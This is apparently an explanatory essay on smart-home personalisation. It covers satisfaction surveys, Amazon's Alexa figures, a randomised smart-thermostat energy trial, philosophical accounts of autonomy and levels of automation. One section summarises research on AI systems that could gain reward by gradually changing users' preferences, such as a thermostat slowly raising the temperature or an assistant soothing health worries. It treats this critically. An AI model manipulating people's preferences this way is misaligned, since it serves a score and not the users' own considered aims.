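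Hubert and colleagues found that people who care more about privacy valued personalisation slightly more (0.11), not less as the researchers had expected. These people were also slightly less inclined to use more devices. People can evidently like what personalisation does for them while being uneasy about the data companies need to provide it.

For the second part of the study, the researchers collected 355,340 posts about Amazon's Echo and Alexa, written from 2015 to 2022, from three Reddit forums. They extracted phrases that pair an action with its object, such as "play music", and used software to group phrases that tended to occur together, which produced seven groups. Three concerned simple requests, such as asking the time or playing a song, and others concerned giving commands, changing settings, adding routines and connecting devices. Hubert and colleagues interpret the groups as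 evidence that people use assistants as a hub for personalising their homes.

Some of the phrases suggest that people were posting about problems. The group for changing settings includes "change router", "change wifi" and "change switch name", which people write about when something has stopped working. The researchers note that the posts include complaints and requests for technical support. A count of phrases measures what people discuss on a forum, and they may well discuss a feature more when it gives them trouble.

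### Being satisfied after a disappointment

People can also become satisfied with a device that has let them down, even if it hasn't improved. According to the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs conflict, and they try to remove the conflict. Someone who believes that he buys sensibly and also that his new lock is useless can stop using the lock or decide that it is not so bad.

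Marikyan, Papagiannidis and Alamanos (2020), in *Cognitive Dissonance in Technology Adoption*, surveyed 387 smart-home users who had all had a bad experience, such as a fault during installation or a device that was hard to use. Nearly all had used the technology for at least two years. The survey asked how they had felt about the incident, what they had done next and how satisfied they were overall. People who felt guilty tended to see the technology more favourably and look for good news about it, while those who regretted the purchase tended to see it less favourably and switch to something else. Satisfaction was higher among those who had come to see it more favourably (0.52) and lower among those who had stopped using it or switched (−0.34).

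Marikyan and colleagues conclude that people can be satisfied after a disappointment if they adjust their attitudes. Their evidence also fits a simpler explanation. They measured attitude change by asking how people's liking for the technology had changed after the incident, and people who have come to like it more will naturally report being satisfied. Their liking may also have grown for a good reason, such as an update that fixed the fault. Falling short of expectations explained only about 3% of the differences in how much people doubted their purchase. The survey doesn't show how often people talk themselves into liking a smart home, but it does give a reason to be cautious about Ben's rating of the thermostat, since he chose it, paid for it and persuaded the family to accept it.

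### What Amazon counts

The figures reported for the newest assistants are much more impressive, and those given here are Amazon's own. Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI*, an interview with Daniel Rausch, reported that customers were using Alexa+ two to three times as often as the old Alexa. Amazon told Modern Retail (2026) that they used it five times as much for recipes. According to Briefly's *Amazon wants Alexa+ to be the reason you keep Prime*, Rausch also told CNBC that engagement rises every week that a customer has the assistant, and called this "the sign of a hit product".

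These increases are probably real, since people do more with an assistant that can hold a conversation. But a conversational assistant can also lead people to talk more for the same result. Somebody who used to say "Set a timer" may now discuss dinner for five minutes, either because they enjoy it or because it takes that long to find a recipe. If Amazon averages only over people who are still using Alexa+, the weekly figure can also rise simply because the least interested customers have dropped out.

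The largest user totals are for Amazon's shopping assistant, now called Alexa for Shopping, which helps people buy things from Amazon and does not control home devices. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, reports that it had over 400 million users in a year. Three months earlier, according to Retail Dive (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the total at more than 350 million and said that active users had nearly doubled in a year while interactions had risen fivefold. The average active user was therefore interacting with it at least two and a half times as much as a year earlier.

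Jassy added that American customers who use the shopping assistant spend 40% more per order, and that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime, Amazon's paid membership, at a nearly 25% higher rate. These are benefits to Amazon. The customers may have found better products, or they may have bought more than they meant to. They may also have used the assistant mainly for big purchases, in which case it didn't cause the extra spending.

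*Amazon: 97% of our devices are ready for Alexa+* (Gülen, 2026) reports another of Amazon's figures, that 97% of the Alexa devices the company has ever shipped can run the new assistant. This figure does not show how many people use the assistant, and some of those devices are presumably no longer in use.

Independent research on what happens after the first months is less favourable, though it concerns older technology. *In pursuit of thermal comfort* (Vasalou, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research by Hargreaves and colleagues in which many households found smart-home technology complicated and used fewer of its features over time, or kept to a few basic ones. Vasalou and colleagues followed 11 British households for three weeks as they used Squid, a heating controller that balances the price of energy against the temperatures people like. They found that households had to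 do hidden work before they could use its AI, and that work would appear as engagement in server data.

A decline in use isn't necessarily a failure. People may stop opening an app because the heating now runs automatically. As with the untouched Californian thermostats, though, usage logs can't show whether users are content.

### A randomised test of energy savings

Measuring a benefit requires a comparison with similar homes that did not get the device. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison for 1,385 households in northern and central California. In 2012 and early 2013, recruiters approached people in shopping centres, markets and festivals and signed up homeowners who had central air conditioning, a smartphone and fast internet. The researchers randomly assigned each household either to get a free, professionally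 installed smart thermostat or to a control group that kept its existing thermostat.

The thermostat was programmable and did not learn habits. People entered a schedule and could change the temperature from their phones. The software learned how fast each house warmed and cooled so it could time changes between setpoints, and it showed people how their settings compared with those of similar households. If someone overrode the schedule in a way that saved energy, the software offered to make the change permanent.

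Of the households offered a thermostat, 73% ended up with one. Most of the rest declined, and in some homes the installation failed. Because households that accept may differ from those that refuse, the researchers compared the two randomly chosen groups rather than homes with and without the device. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the homes that never got one. They had 18 months of meter readings, with more than 16 million hourly records for electricity and almost 700,000 daily records for gas.

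| | Electricity | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Saving that engineers predicted for these homes | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Measured effect of the thermostat | 0.09% less | 1.70% more |
| Range that the data allow (95% confidence) | 3.9% less to 3.7% more | 2.2% less to 5.6% more |

Neither measured effect differs significantly from zero. For gas, even the most favourable end of the range falls well short of the predicted saving. The electricity result is less decisive. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed estimate rules out the predicted saving there too, but the standard error they print beside it is too large for that, and a saving of 1.3% lies well within the range. Savings as large as manufacturers advertised look implausible for both gas and electricity. Nest claimed 10% to 12% on heating and ecobee up to 23% on heating and cooling, although those percentages do not apply to a household's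 whole energy use.

To find out why the savings were missing, the researchers examined a log of almost four million events from 372 of the thermostats. Half of the users entered a schedule on the day of installation, and users scheduled an average of 3.7 temperature changes a day. The average scheduled heating temperature was about 64°F (18°C), below the 68°F (20°C) that the US Department of Energy recommends. But users also overrode the schedule nearly 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer, and the phone app let them do this without getting out of bed.

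Households that scheduled more changes than the typical household used about 8% less gas than the control group, and the tenth that scheduled the most used about 19% less. The tenth that overrode most often used about 32% more. Brandon and colleagues warn against treating these differences as effects of the thermostat, because people who write detailed schedules may be careful with energy anyway, and people who constantly override may be at home all day or feel the cold. They argue that engineers predict savings by assuming everybody behaves like the careful group.

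The one encouraging result was that, on 18 days when the electricity company asked customers to cut back, homes with the new thermostat used 4% less electricity than they would have otherwise. The effect did not appear on days with other kinds of alert, so it may depend on how the company delivered the message.

The experiment is limited as evidence about a home like Ana and Ben's. A thermostat that learns might do better, because it would lower the heating for people who never write a schedule, or worse, because it would learn from their wasteful overrides. The researchers also couldn't see what temperatures the control group chose. If the new thermostats made homes more comfortable for the same amount of energy, meter readings would not show that benefit. Brandon and colleagues ask why smart thermostats are so popular when they save so little, and suggest that people may value them for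 coping with extreme weather.

### Does a popular device serve its owners?

Somebody who sells these devices might reply that none of this matters much, because people rate them highly and keep using them, so the devices must be serving them. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People rate their smart-home devices highly.
2. They keep using them.
3. People who like a device and keep using it are getting what they want from it.
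4. A device that gives people what they want serves them.

The ratings are moderately positive. In the survey of 457 Americans, satisfaction averaged 4.9 out of 7, where 4 is neutral. A rating of the whole device can hide a poor opinion of one feature, such as the one early Nest owners had of the thermostat's learning. Most of these ratings come from one person per home.

Evidence that people keep using the devices is weaker than it seems, because researchers have mostly asked people whether they intend to, and a thermostat keeps working whether or not its owner would choose it again. Continued use is stronger evidence that people would choose a product again when they have to keep paying for it, as with a subscription.

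The clearest gap between the measures is between liking a device and getting what one wants from it. People are good judges of things they can feel, such as whether they are warm, but poor judges of things they can't see, such as what the gas bill would have been with another thermostat. If users like a thermostat because they believe it saves money, their satisfaction may rest on a mistake that living with it will never correct. They may also have talked themselves into liking it after they bought it.

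Sellers can reasonably reply that outsiders have no better measure than what users say, since no instrument can detect whether someone's evening was pleasant. Brandon and colleagues judged the thermostats by energy use because it matters to governments that subsidise them, but the households may have wanted comfort. Calling a thermostat useless when the family is warm and content replaces the family's goal with a different one.

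This answer works for comfort but not for savings. A randomised experiment with meter readings is a far better measure of whether a device lowers the bill than the owner's opinion, and it doesn't impose anybody else's goal on an owner who bought the device to save money. Comfort can also be measured better, without an outside expert. Ben could turn the learning off for alternate fortnights, and everyone in the house could rate the temperature separately without knowing whether it was on. The family would still be the judges, but they could compare the two settings, and the ratings would include Ana's and her son's.

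Even a perfect measure of what people want would not settle whether a system helps them, because people want things that conflict. The Californian households wrote thrifty schedules and then overrode them almost twice a day. The phone app helped them defeat their own plans if the schedules expressed what they wanted, but it freed them from schedules written in a more disciplined mood if the overrides did. The meter readings and the log fit both interpretations, and the households themselves might have answered differently at different times of day.

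## Autonomy: when help leaves a person in charge

The Californian households that wrote thrifty schedules and then overrode them always had control, meaning the power to make a device do, or stop doing, something. Yet a person who keeps undoing a plan they believe in is hardly in charge of the heating. Having control over a device, feeling in charge, and living by aims one would endorse on reflection are three different things, but people often cite evidence about one as if it were evidence about another.

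### Power, feeling and aims

Control is easy to check. Ana controls tonight's temperature if the boiler fires when she turns the dial, but she doesn't control the heating schedule if it is in an app and only Ben knows the password. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns whether people can act as they want, from autonomy, which concerns whether the wants that move them are really their own.

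Researchers measure the feeling of control with questionnaires, often drawing on Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. In *To Be or Not to Be in Thrall*, Schweitzer and Van den Hende (2016) use the theory to describe whether people have the choice to start, regulate and carry out an action they want to take. Psychologists in this tradition call the feeling of control "autonomy", so a finding that a gadget raises its users' autonomy may mean only that they feel freer. *What Constitutes Experiences of Autonomy in Digital Technology Use* (2026), a review of their research, reports that phones, games and social media can either satisfy or frustrate people's need for autonomy.

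Giving a smart product a nickname can make people feel more in control of it, though it doesn't change what they can make it do. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Smart Product Breakthroughs Depend on Customer Control*, about 30% of more than 8,000 customers of a European appliance maker had nicknamed their smart kitchen machine. In three experiments, nicknaming a product restored some of people's sense of control over it.

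People can also fear for their autonomy when their control is not at risk. Schweitzer and Van den Hende gave 134 people a description of an imaginary health monitor that would test their blood, track their meals and exercise, and suggest what to buy and cook. Participants then had five minutes to list its advantages and disadvantages. Of the 197 disadvantages, 73 concerned disempowerment, mostly depending on the device and losing the ability to judge for oneself what a healthy life is. Users could have ignored the monitor's suggestions, but one participant still foresaw "stultification because you no longer think for yourself".

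### What makes an aim one's own

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Someone wants the room warmer, which is a first-order desire. She may also want not to be a person who reaches for the phone at the first chill, which is a second-order desire. When people want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

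Frankfurt illustrated the idea with three drug addicts. One hates his addiction and takes the drug against his will, because the desire that wins is not the one he wants to win. Another, whom he calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. The third is delighted to be an addict and would renew the craving if it faded. His will is not free, since the craving would move him even if he wanted it not to, but he still takes the drug of his own free will.

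Suppose Ben schedules 18°C for the evenings to save gas, gets cold at nine and turns the heating up. If he wishes he had kept to the schedule, he resembles the unwilling addict on a very small scale. If he set the schedule on a virtuous impulse and never really endorsed it, the override is the choice he endorses. He may also have no view about which desire he should act on. Frankfurt calls this acting wantonly and allows that adults sometimes do it. Many people are probably wantons about their heating most of the time, and they would lose little autonomy if a device chose the temperature for them.

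Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. One difficulty was saying what it means to identify with a desire. If it means admitting that one has the desire, the unwilling addict identifies with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, nobody is autonomous in acting on a trait they would rather not have. Gerald Dworkin had made identification part of his own theory but dropped the requirement, partly because of such objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he came to think that autonomy involves the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. Ana has never asked herself whether she wants 20°C, and on Dworkin's later view that doesn't matter as long as she could. A learned schedule that appears only on Ben's phone makes her less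 likely ever to ask.

Outside influence can also produce second-order wants, and testing those against third-order wants only moves the problem up a level. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to a desire, but a skilful manipulator could produce that commitment too. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman therefore looked at how a desire came about. He set three conditions, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

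### The argument for a conflict

Many people suspect that a home that learns inherently reduces its occupants' autonomy. They reason that making decisions is part of autonomy and personalisation moves decisions from people to devices, so the better a home personalises, the less autonomous its occupants become.

When people type in their own settings, personalisation leaves the decisions with them. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on robots that adapt to their users, calls this customisation and reserves "personalisation" for changes that the system initiates. Even a device that learns habits takes over a decision only if somebody was making it. Most of the Californian households with ecobee thermostats ran only the factory's schedules, so a thermostat that learned from them would have replaced the manufacturer's choice with one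 based on their own behaviour. In other cases personalisation does move decisions to the device, as when the thermostat took over the evening temperature from Ana's mother.

The argument's use of the word "better" is also a problem. A perfect habit-learning thermostat would set the temperature Ben would have chosen, so he would get the same result without choosing it. Whether he would lose any autonomy depends on how much he values making the choice himself.

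Autonomy involves making decisions, but not necessarily every decision. Frankfurt points out that some people are naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort. Similarly, someone who wants a warm house and never thinks about the boiler is living by her own aim. But people express what they care about through some decisions. In experiments that the MIT Sloan article describes, people were especially unwilling to delegate tasks they identified with, such as driving for a driving enthusiast. Some people also found meaning in cooking, lawn care and even vacuuming. De Bellis, Johar and Poletti, in *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products*, found that people who see meaning in manual work rate self-operating products less favourably and buy them less often. A robot that cooks dinner might therefore help someone who finds cooking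 a chore, but take away something that matters to someone who enjoys it.

Even if personalisation always took over decisions that mattered, it would not necessarily reduce a person's autonomy overall, because they might gain more elsewhere. A more defensible claim is that personalisation reduces people's autonomy when it takes over decisions through which they form, express or revise aims they care about, and doesn't serve those aims better in return. Andriella and colleagues draw a similar line between support, which enhances a person's ability to act, and substitution, which replaces their judgement or action.

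### The case for delegation

Goergen, Nyilasy and de Bellis (2023) argue in *Zero-Sum Beliefs in Autonomy Influence Consumer Perception and Use of Autonomous Products* that self-operating products increase their owners' autonomy by saving them time and freeing them from chores. Similarly, people who hire an accountant give up decisions about allowable expenses so they can attend to something else, and they don't usually think they have surrendered part of their lives.

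The time a smart thermostat saves is trivial. If each override takes ten seconds, eliminating them all would have saved the households in the Californian experiment under two hours a year. Not having to think about the heating may be worth more, but is harder to measure. Freed attention also helps only if it goes to something the person values. De Bellis and colleagues found that stressing the time gained for meaningful activities made people who value manual work more willing to adopt such products, but this doesn't show how people use the time afterwards.

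Televisions are a harder case, because people find out what they like partly by choosing films. A home screen that reduces thousands of films to ten spares people a tedious search, but it also removes most films from consideration. In *Human autonomy with AI in the loop*, Catena, Tummolini and Santucci (2025) understand autonomy as self-control. They argue that recommender systems can strengthen people's self-control by filtering information, or act as a remote control that narrows what people are free to do.

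The case for delegation is strongest when a person could not have done the task alone. Suppose Ana's uncle Leo has had little use of his arms since an accident. A carer used to close his curtains, turn down the heating and switch off the lights at nine, because that was when her shift ended. Now the house does this when he tells it he is going to bed, and it has learned that he stays up late on Fridays. Leo can now choose his own bedtime, although the argument for a conflict would count him as having handed decisions to a machine.

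Leo's case shows that how much autonomy a person gains or loses through automation depends on what they would do without it. An able-bodied person who automates the lights stops using a switch, whereas Leo no longer has to ask someone for help. Dworkin held that disabilities are compatible with autonomy. Christman replied that it was then unclear what ability autonomy requires. One plausible answer is the ability to make sure one's aims are carried out and to change those aims, whoever or whatever does the physical work.

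Some philosophers hold that people who live under somebody else's command are not autonomous, even if they freely chose the arrangement. Critics answer that this view reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of. If a care company sets Leo's routines and he can't alter them, the stricter philosophers would say he has exchanged one authority for another. They would object much less if he set the routines himself.

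Andriella and colleagues list assistive robots that help older people stay independent as a typical use of personalisation, but they also warn about robots that do tasks people could have done themselves. People who depend on such help may lose confidence and skill, and may abruptly lose their independence if the system is withdrawn. Suppose Leo can press a light switch with some effort and wants to keep that ability. Lights that always come on before he reaches the switch may be convenient, but they work against that aim.

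### Why people expect to lose

Ordinary buyers are more doubtful about delegation than the people who study it. The research behind the MIT Sloan article included a representative survey of 1,007 people living in Western Europe, run with help from a home-appliance manufacturer and a non-profit organisation. Respondents valued the convenience of smart products and the time they save, but the researchers concluded that the loss of control reduced both adoption and satisfaction. Respondents feared that relying too much on the products would make them lose control over their lives and forget how to cook, clean or even think. They also feared losing control over their data, and this fear put them off more than high prices or poor reliability did.

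The article's best-known claim comes from three other studies, in which most people saw a trade-off between a product's autonomy and their own. The researchers sum this up as "When a smart product gains autonomy, I automatically lose it." *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, by Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis, later reported six studies with 39,004 participants in all: two surveys of representative samples, three experiments and a field study on social media. Most respondents thought in zero-sum terms, and the researchers found that this caused some of their aversion to new technology. The aversion weakened when the researchers persuaded people that the amount of autonomy is not fixed, or aligned the technology's goals with people's own.

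Nyilasy and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to initiate and execute actions independently, so their results concern who acts, not whose aims the action serves. They regard the zero-sum belief, that a device gains autonomy only at the user's expense, as often mistaken because both can gain. But their respondents were not necessarily confused. If the thermostat sets tonight's temperature, Ben doesn't, so the belief is true for that decision. It can be false for his week as a whole, because he may be freer if he doesn't spend an evening adjusting the heating.

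In *Designing the user experience of a spatiotemporal automated home heating system*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Nottingham, Kruusimagi (2017) gave people prototype interfaces for heating that runs largely by itself. Making the heating more automatic did not directly reduce their sense of control. They felt in control when the heating behaved as they expected, and felt a lack of control when it didn't.

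The early Nest owner's experience fits this finding well, since he felt he had lost control even though he could still turn the dial as easily as when he bought the thermostat. The MIT Sloan article also reports experiments that fit, in which business students felt less control over products that moved by themselves than over stationary ones. They felt more control when a product moved in a systematic pattern, such as a zigzag, than when it moved at random.

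The Nottingham finding comes from prototypes in a single thesis, so it can't show how common such feelings are. The zero-sum studies are far larger, but they mostly measure what people believe and whether they would adopt a product, not how they feel after using it for a winter. Both results can hold if people expect to lose control but don't feel the loss once they use a predictable device. But people can also stop feeling a loss because they have lowered their expectations. For example, the thermostat won't surprise Ana if she no longer expects any say in the heating.

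### Lost autonomy that looks like success

Andriella and colleagues define the erosion of autonomy as a gradual reduction in a person's capacity, opportunity or motivation to decide and act independently. They argue that this erosion is hard to detect in a system's own data, because the behaviours that cause it tend to "register as success". A robot that anticipates what people want and spares them effort will score well on efficiency, compliance and often engagement.

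If Ana and Ben's household made no overrides for a year, a researcher could not tell from the records whether the family were content or had never learned how to change the schedule. The same was true of the untouched Californian thermostats. Andriella and colleagues recommend measuring autonomy, confidence and retained skills over time. In a home, a researcher could do this simply, by asking each person separately what temperature the house will be at seven tomorrow morning and whether they want that, and then asking them to change it.

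The argument draws on workshops and earlier research rather than new measurements, and it concerns robots, which may influence people more strongly than a wall-mounted device does. But the same logic applies to any device that uses how rarely people intervene to measure its own performance. A satisfaction survey would not fully solve the problem either, because the device may have changed what satisfies people.

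### Half a degree a month

Suppose the family's thermostat raises its evening setting by half a degree a month, from 20°C in October to 23°C in April, and they get used to it without noticing. In April all three say that 23°C is just right and that 20°C feels cold. They have not overridden the thermostat, and their ratings are as high as ever.

Nothing is wrong if we judge only by what the family want now. They like 23°C and are happy to like it, much as Frankfurt's willing addict is happy with his craving. Frankfurt accepted that people can act of their own free will on a desire that someone else deliberately gave them, so on his 1971 account the drift does not by itself make the family less free.

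Under Christman's conditions, the son is autonomous about the temperature after the drift, but Ben is not. Ben's taste for 23°C fails the conditions because he bought the thermostat to save gas and would have stopped the drift in November if he had known about it. The son's taste meets them because he had been turning the dial up to 22°C all along and would have been delighted by the drift. If a gas supplier had secretly arranged the drift to sell more gas, the son might also have a separate complaint about manipulation.

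The result of the test depends on how much of the process a person attends to. Ben might accept each half-degree rise as too small to matter but reject the whole six months' change. The test should require him to attend to the whole process, because otherwise a manipulator could get any change past it by making the steps small enough. Ben might also persuade himself that he had always liked a warm house. Christman rules out such self-deception, but neither Ben nor a researcher could easily detect it.

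The change cannot be wrong just because nobody noticed it. People who grew up in houses at 17°C never agreed to find 17°C normal, and Christman starts by observing that nobody is self-made. Nor is gradual change wrong in itself. Ben could ask the thermostat to lower the evening temperature by half a degree a month to get him used to 18°C. He would feel these steps no more than he felt the upward ones, but he would have chosen the process. Ana and her son would not have chosen it unless he had asked them.

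*Beyond History* takes up Mele's argument that autonomy depends on more than how a desire began. People must also be autonomous in continuing to hold the desire and in letting it influence what they do. If the family discover the drift in April, try a week at 20°C and decide to return to 23°C, they have made the taste their own, though it began without their knowledge. The son welcomed the warmth as it came, but if he later finds that he can't sleep in a cool room and wishes he could, he is no longer autonomous about his taste for warmth.

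### Which preferences a device should serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats the same problem mathematically. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that has learned to maximise her future satisfaction may soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well, because soothing her works better. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

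The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge a step, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Actions can change θ as well as the world. The total score is

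total = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(last step)

and somebody has to decide which θ belongs in each term. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have. They say that a system influences a person if θ develops differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing.

An example of the drift with made-up numbers shows why the choice matters. The thermostat can set either 20°C or 23°C on each of ten evenings, and one evening at 23°C permanently changes the family's taste. Before the change, they rate an evening at 20°C 7 and one at 23°C 4. Afterwards, they rate 20°C 3 and 23°C 9.

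If the family judge each evening by their taste at the time, keeping the house at 20°C earns 70 points. Warming it earns 4 points on the first evening and 9 on each of the other nine, for a total of 85. By this measure, the system should change their taste, because the new taste earns higher scores. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a change of taste is permanent. A system that maximises scores given at the time, and plans far enough ahead, will always have an incentive to cause the change if the new taste allows a higher long-run average score. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective. A thermostat trained to minimise overrides would too.

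Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement counts. The table applies each one to the toy thermostat.

| Whose judgement counts | What the thermostat does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The family's taste on each evening | Warms the house (85 points to 70) | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to please |
| Their taste at the end | Warms the house (90 to 70) | Ignores what they wanted before |
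| Their taste at the start | Stays at 20°C (70 to 40) | Holds them to it if they later change their minds |
| The taste they would have had without the system | Stays at 20°C | Gives up on helping them improve their preferences |
| Their taste each evening, but the system may not influence it | Stays at 20°C | May allow almost no action at all |
| Their taste tonight, with no thought for tomorrow | Stays at 20°C (7 to 4) | Can still influence people, as clickbait does, and plans badly |
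| One taste that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to pick |
| Every taste they could have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | Stays at 20°C | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last of these, because it would still allow influence that a person would welcome both before and after. They acknowledge that it is often too cautious, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism. The proposal also requires a clear idea of what doing nothing means. A thermostat has to set some temperature, so somebody must decide whether the baseline is a cold house, the factory schedule or last year's settings.

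Five of the eight answers keep the house at 20°C, which seems right for a family whose heating has drifted without their knowledge. But the household could instead be an elderly couple who have always lived in a cold, damp house and would love a warmer one once they had tried it, with 16°C and 19°C as the two temperatures. If the scores were the same, those five answers would keep the couple's house at 16°C. Carroll and colleagues say of their own examples that changing the story without changing the mathematics can change people's view of what the system should do, so the formal model alone may not be enough to identify the right objective.

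Christman's conditions supply some of the missing information because they depend on whether a person would have accepted the way a taste developed. The model specifies which action changes the family's taste, but not whether they would have resisted the change if they had seen it happening. To find out, the thermostat could show everyone in the house in January that the evening setting has risen by 1.5°C since October, and offer a week at 20°C. Ben could then stop the drift, and his son could argue for keeping the warmer setting.

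## Shared control: overrides, confirmations and explanations

The thermostat could share control of the heating with the family by showing everyone in January how far the evening temperature had risen and offering a week at 20°C. It could also ask before each half-degree rise, report each rise afterwards, or change the temperature silently and leave the family to turn the dial if they minded. These arrangements differ in how much attention they take and how long a mistake can go uncorrected.

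### From suggesting to acting silently

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The table applies the scale to lowering the heating at bedtime.

| Level | What the computer does | In Ben's house |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Ben turns the dial |
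| 2 to 4 | Lists all the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | The app suggests 17°C |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The app proposes 17°C and waits for a yes |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to object, then acts | The heating goes down in ten minutes unless Ben cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The heating goes down and Ben gets a notification |
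| 8 | Acts, and reports only if somebody asks | Ben can find the change if he opens the app |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if the software decides to | Ben hears about some changes and not others |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Turning the dial has no effect |

Google's newest Nest thermostat is at level 5 on "Suggestions" and level 7 on "Automatic". The older Auto-Schedule is closest to level 8, since users can see the changed schedule if they look in the app. But the scale describes one person and one machine. On "Suggestions", Ben gets a question on his phone, while Ana, who never opens the app, finds out why the temperature has changed only if she asks, so the same setting is level 5 for him and roughly level 8 for her.

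Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four parts: collecting information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each part to a different degree. On the "Suggestions" setting, the thermostat collects and analyses data on the family's movements and dial turns without asking anybody, and the question on Ben's phone covers only the choice.

They recommended judging a level of automation first by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of errors. They argued that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. At level 7, Ben no longer sets the temperature, but he has to read notifications and catch mistakes.

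### When to ask

A simple rule for choosing between asking first and acting unasked compares the expected cost of each. Let p be the probability that an action is what the person wants, W the cost to them of a wrong action, and A the cost of interrupting them with a question. A device that acts unasked is wrong in a fraction 1 − p of cases, so acting costs (1 − p) × W on average. Asking costs A every time, but the person can stop the wrong actions. The device should therefore act unasked if

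(1 − p) × W < A

Suppose that p, the probability that the device is right, is 0.95, and that A, the harm of interrupting someone with a question, is 1. If wrongly turning off the living-room light on someone who is reading is ten times as bad as a question, the expected harm of acting is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the device should act without asking. If wrongly turning the heating down on someone in bed with flu is 40 times as bad as a question, the expected harm is 2, and the device should ask. At this value of p, acting and asking are equally bad when W, the harm of a wrong action, is 20. When W is 40, the device should act unasked only if it is right more than 97.5% of the time.

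Anything that makes a mistake easier to undo lowers W, so a device with a good override button can ask less often. People seem to think this way too. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*, Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues (2026) held workshops in which 20 designers and architects imagined uses for robotic walls that change shape, for instance by bulging into a shelf. The participants accepted automatic movement more readily when it was temporary and reversible. But people can undo only the mistakes they notice, and Ana and Ben's family would not have noticed a change of half a degree a month.

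The rule depends on the device's estimate of p, which may be too high. If a device is right 85% of the time but estimates 95%, it will turn off the reader's light without asking, at an expected cost of 1.5, when it should ask first. The rule also treats every correct action as worth taking. If lowering a blind would save Ana only half as much trouble as answering a question about it, and lowering it at the wrong moment would annoy her a lot, the device should neither lower the blind nor ask.

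People also don't always read the questions they answer. If Ben reads only one in four and approves the rest, asking prevents only a quarter of the wrong actions. In the heating example, each question would then have a benefit of 0.5 and a burden of 1. The rule would favour acting without asking, although doing less would be a better response. It may help to ask once for permission to handle a whole class of cases, as Amazon does when customers let Alexa act on its hunches. One question then covers hundreds of actions, but somebody who agrees in November may not have thought of a night in February when a guest is asleep on the sofa. In a shared home, a wrong action may also affect someone other than the person who answers, so Ben bears A but Ana's mother may bear W.

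The rule's most serious omission is that some people value deciding for its own sake. If making a decision is worth V to somebody, the condition for acting unasked becomes

(1 − p) × W + V < A

V is probably close to zero for the hall light for most people, but it may be large for what to cook. When V is greater than A, the device should ask even if it is certain to be right. A record of accepted suggestions wouldn't reveal V, because a person who enjoys choosing may choose exactly what the device predicted.

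### Three thermostats in thirty homes

Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, tested different ways of delegating heating decisions. For four weeks in February and March 2015, 30 British households controlled their heating through a tablet while the price of energy changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p. The researchers took the prices from old market data. To make them matter, they gave each household £100, deducted its heating costs every day and let it keep what was left. A household responding to every price by hand would have had to decide 48 times a day how much warmth to give up.

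The researchers assigned ten households to each of three designs. People with the manual thermostat moved four sliders to say how warm they wanted the house at different prices, and the thermostat followed those settings. The direct-learning thermostat used Bayesian updating to estimate those temperatures from the changes people made, and always heated to its own estimate. People sometimes had to press the plus button several times to raise the setpoint by half a degree, because the thermostat treated each press only as noisy evidence. The indirect-learning thermostat also learned from each change, but it gave people the temperature they had asked for and held it for an hour before returning to its estimate.

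All three designs had a boost button that ran the heating for an hour. On the learning thermostats, the software did not learn from boosts, so the button gave users a simple way to flag an exception.

| Average per household over the four weeks | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature changes on the main screen | 36.7 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Schedule changes | 18.2 | 47.8 | 21.8 |
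| Boosts | 17.5 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
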